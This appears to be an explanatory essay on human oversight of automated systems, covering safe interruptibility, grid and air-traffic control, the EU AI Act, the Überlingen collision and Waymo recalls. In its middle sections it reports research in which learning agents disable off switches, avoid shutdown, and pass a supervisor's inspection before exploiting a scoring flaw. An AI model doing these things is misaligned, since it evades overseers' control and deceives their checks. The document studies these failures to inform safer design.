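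The best objection to deferring is that the machine sometimes has better information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has inspected its workspace and found dangers its supervisor can't see. A supervisor who overrides such a robot too often wastes its abilities. But when there is time, the coordinator can show the engineer what it has found and let the engineer decide again. This keeps most of the benefit of the machine's information without relying on its estimate of the engineer.

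People should write any necessary exceptions in advance. The toddler's family can decide who gets access to the switch, so that the car doesn't have to judge each press. Similarly, a control room can list its authorised operators and the commands each may give. If an authorised engineer's order looks mistaken, the coordinator can warn the engineer and ask for confirmation. Once the engineer confirms, it carries out the order unless doing so would breach a safety envelope that people have set.

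*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) proposes a shutdown method that does not depend on the system's estimates. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of models in which a machine learns people's goals by working with them. The paper calls for a shutdown module small and simple enough that engineers could rigorously verify its code. The module would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. The system should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module and a small incentive to keep it.

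### What a system learns from being overridden

A coordinator that keeps learning after launch may also learn from the overrides. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it gets no reward. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors and sort boxes, although carrying is the more important job and nobody meant to discourage it. It might instead learn to prevent the shutdown.

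Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table Q(s, a) of the reward that each action a leads to in each situation s. After each step, they move the entry for the last action towards one of these targets, where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest value in the table for s′
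- Sarsa: r + γ × the value of the action that actually comes next

The best action outside is to carry a box, which is worth 1, so with γ close to 1, Q-learning estimates the value of going outside at about 1, however often someone shuts the robot down there. Sarsa estimates it at about 0.5, because half the time the next action is a shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa gains it if the update uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

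The proofs assume that the robot keeps trying every action in every situation, so people can't interrupt it every time from the start. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can have the same property. A coordinator should, however, prepare for planned interruptions. If engineers shut it down every night at two o'clock, it should finish or hand over its tasks beforehand.

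### Learning to get round the supervisor

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to anything that changes an action after the program has chosen it, including safety filters, faulty motors and human vetoes. The paper distinguishes two ways a program can learn to avoid such changes. The program can steer towards situations with less supervision, for instance by disabling an off switch, or it can adapt its choices to pass the supervisor's checks.

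They tested four learning methods on a task that a program can do in simulation or in reality. Doing it properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring earns 1 more in either place. When the program chooses reality, a supervisor first runs it in the simulation, and aborts the real task if the program exploits the flaw there. An aborted task scores −3. Each method produced the same behaviour in all 100 training runs:

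| Learning method | Behaviour it learned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, tries to exploit the flaw, gets caught | −3 |
| Sarsa, updating on its own choices | The same | −3 |
| Sarsa, updating on what actually happened | Chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Chooses reality, does the task properly in the supervisor's simulation, then exploits the flaw in reality | 3 |

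Evolution strategies vary a program at random and keep the versions with the highest total reward. They earned the most reward by producing a program that passes inspection and then does what the inspection was meant to prevent. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the lowest-scoring programs may be preferable, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the scoring is flawed. They also cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a program learned to produce inputs that defeated a filter on its actions. A learned filter may therefore be a weak safeguard for a system that is still learning.

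Ignoring interventions also has a drawback. In another test, programs trained with the two methods that left the off switch alone drank a virtual bottle of whisky, which gave a small reward but made most of their later actions go wrong. Programs trained with the two methods that avoided the whisky had disabled the switch. Designers can get good behaviour in both cases if they specify in the learning rule which changes are commands from a supervisor and which are facts about the world. For a road coordinator, a veto by traffic staff is a command, and a sign that has stopped working is a fact about the world.

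The problem is harder in a fleet because when people stop one robot, its neighbours meet unusual traffic and may learn from it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions that protect robots which learn from the whole group's actions, and shows that these conditions aren't enough for robots that learn independently. Independent learners can still be safe if they detect interruptions and exclude the affected observations from training.

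When an operator vetoes the use of a line because a repair crew is working there, operators need the coordinator to learn about the crew without learning to avoid vetoes. If it learned nothing, it would keep proposing to use the line. One way to meet both needs is to leave vetoes out of the automatic reward, record them with the operator's reasons, and have people review the record before they change the objective or add the missing data.

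### Who acts if nobody answers

Operators can have more or less authority over a system, and the practical difference shows most clearly when nobody responds to it. In descending order of human authority, the main designs are:

| Design | If nobody responds | Time it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Nothing happens | An hour or more | Planning how to divide airspace |
| Approval before action | Nothing happens | Minutes or more | Restoring power after an outage |
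| Action unless vetoed | The machine goes ahead | Minutes, or seconds if the choice is simple | Routine changes to train times |
| Action with later report | The machine has already acted | Less than people need to react | Balancing load within milliseconds |

*From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) distinguishes advice from approval, though the two look alike in this table. With advice, the operator decides what to do and does it, whereas with approval, the operator evaluates a particular proposal that the machine may then carry out. Advice leaves more of the work with the operator, which takes longer but keeps the operator in practice.

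The choice between approval and veto depends on what the system's action is worth when nobody checks it. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example has an error rate of 10% and has time to check half of the proposals. Under approval, the system earns 6.8 when the engineer checks and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.4. Under a veto, it earns 6.8 when the engineer checks and 4 otherwise, an average of 5.4. Approval is worse than having no engineer unless the engineer checks at least 59% of the proposals.

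Now suppose the action is good only 60% of the time. Acting without a check is worth −2, and asking an engineer who responds is worth 4.6. If the engineer is free half the time, requiring approval is worth 2.3 on average, and allowing a veto is worth 1.3. So a veto suits actions that are worth taking even without a check, and approval suits the rest. Since the machine may overestimate how good its actions are, designers should use measured results to draw this line, and require approval for anything that people couldn't undo.

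Each request also takes the engineer's time. If that time counts as a loss of c, the machine in the original example should ask only when 4 − 12ε is greater than c. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions in which the machine chooses each time between acting and asking. The machine learns when to ask from rewards, with no built-in uncertainty about what people want. Such a system can avoid unnecessary requests, but how well it defers depends on the quality of those rewards.

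Sharma and Pursiainen recommend combining several designs in one infrastructure. Machines handle tasks that are too fast for people, supervisors monitor steady operation, and people approve high-consequence steps such as restoring service. In an unexpected crisis, people also set the goals, the safety limits and when a decision must go to someone more senior. A system may have to switch between these arrangements as events develop, so operators need to practise the changes in simulations.

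### Handing over control

Some recent models treat the handover itself as a decision. Banik and Hovakimyan (2025), in *Flip Co-op*, describe a system that either a person or a machine controls at any moment. Both want to minimise the same total cost, which includes a cost for each attempt to transfer control. When the person is in control, the machine takes over only if the person requests it and the machine accepts. The person keeps control as long as:

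cost under the person < cost under the machine + both transfer costs

Suppose the rest of a task would cost 10 if the person did it and 6 if the machine did. If the transfer costs each of them 1.5, switching to the machine brings the total to 9, so they switch. If it costs each of them 2.5, the total would be 11, so the person carries on. Transfer costs therefore keep control from passing back and forth for small gains.

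When the machine is in control, the person can try to take over without its agreement, but the attempt succeeds only with probability p, which reflects uncertainty about the person's intentions. This is reasonable in a model of a driver who may have touched the wheel by accident. But when a grid engineer gives an explicit order, p needs to be 1, and a control room should treat any lower value as a fault.

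Banik and Hovakimyan derive this rule by assuming that the person and the machine share one measure of cost and that each one's way of controlling the system is known. They also offer a version for goals that differ somewhat. Shekhar and colleagues assume that the system can observe how much authority and attention the person has at each moment. In their model, an attentive operator can evaluate a suggestion carefully, but the same suggestion can lead to a fallback when attention is low. Control rooms rarely meet these conditions. An engineer looking at the right screen may be thinking about something else, and a dispute about whether to cut off a factory or start up an expensive power station is a dispute about the measure of cost itself. The models help show when a handover would be beneficial, but they don't settle who has the right to demand one.

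### In the grid control room

Grid engineers have to plan for failures that haven't happened. Under the N − 1 rule, a grid with N working parts must cope with the loss of any one of them. Suppose two parallel lines each carry 500 megawatts and have a limit of 800. If one fails and its load moves to the other, the remaining line carries 1,000 megawatts, 200 over its limit.

Whether the engineer can wait for the failure depends on the latest moment at which a decision would still work. If the remaining line can stand the overload for 10 minutes, a battery that responds in 1 minute leaves 9 minutes to decide, so the engineer can wait until the line fails before using it. A power station that needs 12 minutes to change its output would have to be called on at least 2 minutes before the failure. Mussi and colleagues accordingly distinguish remedial actions, which engineers keep ready to use in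 real time, from preventive ones, which they take in advance when remedies are slow or the risk is high.

Engineers now mostly explore the options by hand and check them in simulations, with little help from automated assistants. They also have to allow for storms, public events and equipment that needs time between switching operations. An assistant that narrows thousands of possible actions to a few good ones could save several of those 9 minutes. Engineers could use that time to check their decisions properly, which lowers their error rate and makes it more useful to consult them.

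When a power line short-circuits, protection equipment typically disconnects it within about a tenth of a second, faster than a person can read an alarm and press a button. Engineers make their decisions beforehand, when they choose the settings that trigger a disconnection, and afterwards, when they decide how to restore the line. They also keep enough spare capacity on the other lines, because the power from a disconnected line can overload its neighbours and start a cascade of further disconnections.

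The French grid operator RTE has tested automated control in a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs keep a simulated grid running. *Learning to Run a Power Network with Trust* (Marot et al., 2022) describes one in which programs could also send the operator an alarm in advance when they had little confidence in their own remedies. Each alarm used up part of a budget that represented the operator's limited attention, so a program had to save its alarms for the cases where human help would be most useful. Because the alarms went to a modelled operator, the competition tested whether programs could recognise their own weak points but did not show whether a real engineer could have saved the grid.

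### Railways and airspace

The work by Mussi and colleagues brings together grid operators from France and the Netherlands, railways from Germany and Switzerland, and Portugal's air traffic service. Railway companies are considering two ways to handle late trains. In one, the AI changes speeds, routes and platforms by itself while supervisors adjust its priorities and its threshold for intervening. In the other, staff and the AI propose changes and check each other's proposals.

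In air traffic control, supervisors divide the airspace into sectors, splitting them when traffic is heavy and merging them when it is light. No integrated tool currently helps them. The proposed AI would recommend a layout on a map, or put one into effect with or without their consent. A supervisor planning up to one or two hours ahead has time to ask why the AI chose a layout. When a controller falls ill or a military exercise closes part of the airspace, a decision is needed within minutes. Collision-avoidance commands are a separate problem because pilots have only seconds to follow them.

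These designs are for future systems, so there are no results from real operation. Mussi and colleagues say nobody has settled how far human oversight is feasible at the higher levels of automation. They also warn against giving people whatever tasks the AI doesn't take. Long periods of monitoring make staff lose interest, and staff who don't understand what the AI can do perform worse under stress. In the formula, such a job raises ε, which weakens the case for asking the operator. A designer who wants dependable overrides has to give operators enough real decisions to stay competent.

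### The legal duty in Europe

European Union law requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that this category includes AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one whose failure could endanger people or property and seriously disrupt the service.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

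The Act doesn't require someone to approve every action, and Sharma and Pursiainen note that it doesn't prohibit fully automated operation. An AI that balances load within milliseconds could comply if engineers can monitor it, change its limits and switch it off. The Act also calls for built-in constraints that the system can't override, and overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An engineer who needs a manager's permission to press the veto button would lack that authority.

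The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date covers uses the Act lists as high-risk, including critical infrastructure, and the later one AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

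Power grid operators will have to define what "a safe state" means for them. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, but a grid has to balance supply and demand every second, so a coordinator that simply stopped sending commands when someone pressed the stop button could cause a blackout. It has to hand control to a simpler automatic system or to engineers who are ready to take over, and operators need to test both fallbacks regularly while the coordinator is still working well.

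## Conflicting commands in the air

An airliner's pilots take instructions from two sources. A controller on the ground uses radio to keep aircraft miles apart, and an onboard computer, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), gives instructions when that separation has failed and a collision may be less than a minute away. On most aircraft, TCAS instructions take effect only if the pilots follow them, so aviation needs a rule for what pilots should do when the controller tells them to do the opposite.

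### How TCAS separates two aircraft

TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance. TCAS then estimates the time to closest approach, which is roughly the distance divided by the closing speed. Two aircraft 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots have 36 seconds left. Above about 20,000 feet, TCAS warns of "traffic" when about 48 seconds remain. At about 35 seconds, if the predicted vertical gap is too small, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

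If both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The computers avoid making the paths cross where they can, which means that the higher aircraft usually climbs. TCAS assumes that each pilot will start within 5 seconds and accelerate at a quarter of g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute. For two aircraft flying level at the same height, with 35 seconds to go, the result depends on both crews:

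| What the crews do | Vertical gap at closest approach |
|---|---|
| Both obey | 1,420 feet |
| One obeys, the other stays level | 710 feet |
| One obeys, the other does the opposite at the same rate | None |

A pilot who ignores the advisory halves the gap that the two crews' advisories are meant to create, while one who does the opposite removes it, because the other crew is moving the same way.

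### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona at night, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was flying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Over Lake Constance, on the border of Germany and Switzerland, both were at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the last two minutes from the flight recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

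One controller in Zurich was handling the whole airspace while his colleague rested, a practice the company had tolerated for years. He was working at two screens with separate radio frequencies, and a delayed Airbus took up most of his attention. Technicians had switched off the direct phone lines to neighbouring control centres, and their work had also disabled the visual conflict alert on his radar.

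| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 128 | A controller in Karlsruhe sees the conflict but can't reach Zurich by telephone |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both start to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the "climb" advisory; the captain answers, "He is guiding us down" |
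| 29 | Zurich repeats its instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people die |

TCAS worked as designed. A simulation by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, found that its first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The controller's instruction came at least a minute too late to preserve the required separation, but it could still have prevented the collision. The Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet before the impact and would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

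The Tupolev captain's choice was understandable. The airline's manual described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. The crew had studied TCAS but never practised with it in a simulator, and the captain may not have known that the other crew would receive the matching instruction. The controller sounded urgent and mentioned conflicting traffic, but placed it ahead to the right when it was on the left. The copilot questioned the descent, but he had no official role on that flight and didn't press the point.

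### Who takes precedence

In October 2002 BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide standards, changed its procedures accordingly. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, from the pilot-training site Code7700, notes that American practice had already given TCAS priority. According to OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff, pilots may still depart from an advisory if something more dangerous threatens the aircraft, such as terrain or a stall.

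The rule rests on two advantages TCAS has in these conflicts, not on machines being better judges than controllers in general. TCAS recalculates every second, whereas the Zurich radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. More importantly, TCAS has already arranged the other aircraft's manoeuvre. The controller can't see that arrangement, and explaining it would use up the time needed to avoid a collision.

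The controller also has to stop giving conflicting instructions. ICAO's procedures required this before the accident, but only once the pilot had reported the manoeuvre. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report theirs, partly because the controller was using the frequency to talk to the Tupolev. BFU therefore recommended that aircraft send their advisories to the controller's screen automatically.

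### How often pilots comply

The rule works only if pilots follow it. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) covers a year of radar data, more than nine million flight hours, from the busiest part of European airspace. Aircraft transponders send details of each advisory to the radar station. The EUROCONTROL researchers started with the 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. They excluded 144 because the messages didn't include the advisory's exact limits, then checked how fast the remaining aircraft were climbing or descending after 8 seconds.

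They scored the responses in two ways. The strict method applies the industry's published thresholds for vertical speed. The other allows the pilot 5 seconds to react and the aircraft time to change speed:

| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method | Allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak, or none | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

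The strict figures are the most widely repeated. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from IFALPA and IFATCA, the international federations of pilots and controllers, repeats that 34% of aircraft manoeuvred in the opposite direction, though most of those aircraft probably didn't. About two thirds of the advisories told a climbing or descending aircraft to level off. If the pilot of an aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet a minute reacts after 5 seconds and then slows the climb exactly as TCAS expects, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute when the 8 seconds are up. The strict method can count this as an opposite response, and Michalski and Drozdowski themselves suspect that it counts too many.

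Compliance is still poor after the correction. When the advisory was to climb or descend, only about a third of crews had complied properly after 8 seconds, even with the allowance for reaction time. Airline pilots followed 59% of all advisories, compared with 40% for business-jet pilots. Among the closest encounters, the average vertical gap after a "descend" advisory was 407 feet in four cases where the pilot followed it and 60 feet in two where the pilot did the opposite. Six cases are too few to estimate the risk, but the difference is consistent with the geometry of the encounters. In a separate two-week sample, TCAS was out of service on 1.4% of airline flights and in a mode that gives warnings but no advisories on another 0.6%.

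Radar can't show why a pilot departed from an advisory. *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries by EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association. Pilots said they had not followed 15% of advisories. The most common reason, given in 45% of those cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. But the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and BFU found that at night, with nothing else in view for comparison, a crew can't safely judge another aircraft's height or direction. The survey's 15% may be compatible with the radar study's 40%, since a pilot who responds too gently probably remembers having followed the advisory.

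Training is another weak point. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots practise the more demanding advisories, which require one aircraft to cross the other's altitude, only about 30% of the time. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of an advisory's duration, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. Their training programme helped.

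Airbus's *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* promotes an autopilot that flies the advisory itself, and a function that reduces the number of advisories by slowing an aircraft's climb or descent near its assigned altitude. In Pritchett and Fleming's study, however, an automatic response greatly reduced the time in compliance during crossing climbs, even though it increased full compliance overall.

### ACAS X and the slow pilot

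TCAS chooses its advisories by rules that engineers wrote and adjusted over decades. Its successor, ACAS X, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed for the FAA, uses a table that a computer calculates in advance. Each entry covers one situation s: the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds, the time to closest approach, the current advisory and whether the pilot has begun to respond. The designers assign a large cost to a near-collision and small costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach:

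J(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]

Here a is an advisory (or none), c(s, a) is its immediate cost in situation s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s′ follows one second later. J(s) is the lowest expected cost from s onwards. In flight, the system estimates the situation from imperfect measurements, averages the table's entries over the situations it may be in, and picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

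The probabilities include the pilot's delay. Suppose the manoeuvre has to begin at least 12 seconds before closest approach, and a pilot who hasn't yet responded has a one-in-six chance of starting in each second, for an average delay of 5 seconds. A planner that assumed every pilot takes exactly 5 seconds could wait until 17 seconds remained to issue the advisory. With variable delays, the pilot would then have a 40% chance of starting too late. An advisory at 25 seconds cuts this to 9%, and one at 35 seconds to 1.5%. Earlier advisories also interrupt more flights that would have passed safely, so the table balances the risk of a late start against unnecessary interruptions.

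Like the Boltzmann model, this model of the pilot doesn't account for repeated errors. A slow pilot may still respond in the next second, but the Tupolev's captain had made up his mind, and each second without a response made a later response less likely. The system therefore also needs to react to what the aircraft is doing.

### When a pilot does the opposite

If one aircraft is flying against its advisory, the computers can swap the two instructions, so that the disobedient crew's manoeuvre becomes the right one and the obedient crew reverses its climb or descent. The TCAS version in use at Überlingen could do this only if the aircraft had crossed in altitude by more than 100 feet. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended at almost the same altitude, so they never met this condition. According to EUROCONTROL's analysis, a modification developed before the accident would have produced a reversal,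 and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it. Version 7.1 of TCAS, which Europe now requires, corrects this fault. ACAS X uses its table to make the same decision, as the expected penalty for keeping the old advisory rises.

A reversal has to come early. Suppose both aircraft are descending at 1,500 feet a minute when the obedient crew hears "climb, climb now". The pilot takes 2.5 seconds to react and then pulls up at 0.35 g. If the command comes 20 seconds before the aircraft pass, they will be about 760 feet apart when they do, compared with about 260 feet if it comes 10 seconds before.

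Reversals are also risky because the disobedient pilot may start to obey and climb just as the other crew is told to climb, leaving both aircraft moving the same way again. TCAS limits reversals partly for this reason and partly because crews would lose trust in a system that kept changing its instructions.

### Three ways to limit a pilot

A pilot can refuse to follow an advisory, but other systems on board can restrict or replace the pilot's commands. Manufacturers disagree about how firmly these systems should do so.

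On modern Airbus airliners, the sidestick sends the pilot's commands to computers, which in normal operation will not bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, load it beyond 2.5 g or let it stall, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing's 777 and 787 make the controls heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can go past it.

The hard limit helps most when a frightened pilot needs the aircraft's full performance. A crew about to hit a mountain can pull the stick fully back without working out where the stall begins. The limit does the most harm when the computer is wrong, as in 2008, when faulty sensor data led the computers of a Qantas A330 to push its nose down in cruise, injuring more than 100 people. The case for letting pilots override the limit rests on emergencies that no designer foresaw. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 recovered from a dive over the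 Pacific at about 5 g, twice the Airbus limit, and landed with a damaged tail. It is harder to establish whether the crew needed that much force.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the two philosophies and conclude that both have risks. They put more weight on consistency, and want manufacturers to justify any departure from their usual design and explain it to existing users. Boeing's 737 MAX, which had two crashes that killed 346 people, shows why consistency matters. Its MCAS software could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor, and pilots could not stop it by pulling back on the column, which had stopped automatic trim on earlier 737s.

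Fighter aircraft use a third design. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't acted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. In 2016 a trainee over Arizona passed out in a hard turn and his aircraft went into a dive. The system pulled it out as his instructor called on him to recover. By 2019 its developers credited it with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft.

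Those saves depend on pilots leaving the system on, so it must rarely interrupt a pilot who is in control. Suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second, which means it loses 100 metres of height every second. A 5 g pull-up takes roughly 140 metres, so a system that acts at the last moment starts the pull-up about 140 metres above the ground. A system that adds two seconds of margin starts it at about 340 metres, and would take over from a pilot on a practice attack who meant to pull out at 250. The designers chose to act very late, which avoids most nuisance activations but leaves little room for an error in the map.

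| Design | What the pilot can do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus hard limits | Nothing beyond the limit in normal operation | Bad sensor data |
| Boeing limits that yield | Push through with extra force | A panicking pilot does so by mistake |
| Automatic ground avoidance | Cancel the recovery | Nuisance activations, after which pilots switch it off |

These designs suit different failures. A hard limit makes sense where no sensible pilot would want to cross it and the sensors are reliable. Automatic recovery makes sense when the pilot may be unconscious, because an unconscious pilot can't hear an advisory, and letting the pilot cancel the recovery has almost no downside.

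### Drones and silent aircraft

An automated drone has no crew to protect, so the rules generally make it give way to crewed aircraft. It can do this only if it has the other aircraft's position. Drone traffic-management services let companies share their flight plans and keep their drones apart, but a crop duster, a glider or a rescue helicopter may not appear in those plans and may not broadcast its position.

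The FAA's rule for small drones, Part 107, requires them to give way to all other aircraft, whether or not those aircraft broadcast their position. It relies on a person to watch for other aircraft, normally while keeping the drone in sight. That doesn't work for a delivery network whose drones fly beyond anyone's view. In August 2025 the FAA proposed that drones on such flights give way to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position, but have priority in many low-altitude areas over one that does not. This would move part of the burden of avoiding a collision to the crewed aircraft's pilot, who may have little chance of spotting a small drone in time.

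European rules for simple flights are similar to Part 107. The remote pilot has to keep the drone in view, scan the sky for crewed aircraft, and end the flight if it puts one at risk. For denser drone traffic, the European Union lets countries designate zones called U-space. If a zone has no air traffic control service, crewed aircraft there must continuously make their position known electronically. If it has one, controllers can temporarily close part of the zone to drones to let a crewed aircraft through.

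Both approaches make detection much easier. A drone flying at 120 metres that can descend at 5 metres a second needs 24 seconds to reach the ground. In that time, a helicopter flying at 60 metres a second covers 1.4 kilometres. A radio signal can reach the drone from well beyond that distance, but a small camera or microphone may not detect a helicopter that far away if it isn't transmitting.

Even where broadcasting is compulsory, transmitters fail and pilots forget to switch them on. A drone that assumes the sky is empty because it receives no signal makes the same mistake as a warehouse planner that ignores a worker whose vest has a flat battery. The drone needs a way to detect aircraft that don't broadcast. If that sensor fails, it should descend and land at a site chosen in advance, because hovering would leave it in the helicopter's path.

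## Obeying police, road workers and emergency crews on the street

Pilots know in advance which of two conflicting commands takes precedence. Drivers do too, because under US traffic laws a police officer's hand signals outrank the traffic lights. A driverless car can follow the same rule only if it works out from its cameras that someone is giving it an order, which takes six steps:

1. Notice the person.
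2. Judge whether they are entitled to command.
3. Read the gesture.
4. Rank the order above traffic lights, lane markings and the planned route.
5. Keep obeying while something hides the person from view.
6. Recognise when the order ends.

A mistake at any step can make the car disobey. If a car got each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would still fail to carry out about 1 command in 17.

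The best evidence of how these steps fail comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In four of the recalls it filed between December 2025 and November 2026, the problem involved cars that failed to obey orders or closures. The cars stay in service during such a recall because the remedy is new software.

### Seeing the person and reading the signal

The faster a car is moving, the earlier it has to detect someone. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour and about 155 metres from 65. Highway crews therefore put signs and cones far ahead of the work, and a car has to obey them even when no worker is in sight.

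A uniform is good evidence of authority, but road workers can stop traffic without one, and a parking attendant may wear the same reflective vest. A person in the road is more likely to be entitled to direct traffic if there is a patrol car with its lights on, a row of cones or a dark traffic light nearby, or if a line of other drivers is obeying them.

To read a gesture, software typically estimates the positions of the person's joints in each camera image and classifies their movement across several images. One image isn't enough, because a raised arm could be the start of a wave or an order to halt. The car also has to work out whom the gesture is for. An officer who holds up one palm and beckons with the other hand is giving opposite orders to two streets. A car that reads both gestures correctly but matches them to the wrong streets will do what the officer has forbidden. Human drivers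 often use eye contact to tell which gesture is meant for them.

### When the officer disappears from view

One of the two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026 followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), citing the federal notice, reports that a car might stop for a hand signal but not stay stopped, and could enter the junction without permission. This is a failure at the fifth step, after the car has completed the first four.

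A designer can easily create this fault by accident. If a planner makes a new decision many times a second using only current sensor data, it has no order to follow once a bus blocks the view. The car has to store the order and estimate whether it still applies.

Suppose an officer's order to stop lasts 30 seconds on average and could end at any moment. Three seconds after a bus hides the officer, the probability that the order is still in force is e^(−3/30), or 90%. Suppose also that entering the junction against the order has a 1% chance of causing a crash that costs $100,000, for an expected cost of $1,000. Holding up 20 cars for another 30 seconds costs $3.33 if each driver's time is worth $20 an hour. The car should therefore wait until the probability that the order still applies falls below 1 in 300, which takes nearly three minutes. A bus rarely blocks the view for that long, so the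 car will usually see the officer again first.

A car that loses sight of the officer directing it should keep obeying an order to stop, but not an order to go. If an officer waves the car through a red light and disappears behind a bus before the car has moved, the car should stay where it is because the permission may have ended.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to Claims Journal, and 界面 reports that the recall covers software from before 17 September. The corrected software therefore seems to have taken about seven weeks to reach the whole fleet.

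### When another rule wins

When a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers must wait while children cross. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, traces the error to an August 2025 change in how Waymo's software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software also had a rule against getting in the way of priority vehicles such as buses. After the change, it could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to get out of the way.

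The second rule had existed before without causing this behaviour. An update to a coordinator's model of people can therefore make it disobey even if nobody changes the rules about obeying, so designers need to retest obedience after every such update.

The first known case was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then continued past its stop arm. The filing reports 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. Engineers identified the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November all the cars received software that prioritizes staying stopped for the bus.

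That did not end the violations. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions a November 2025 letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 instances. A complaint quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* called the updates "clearly not working as intended". In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

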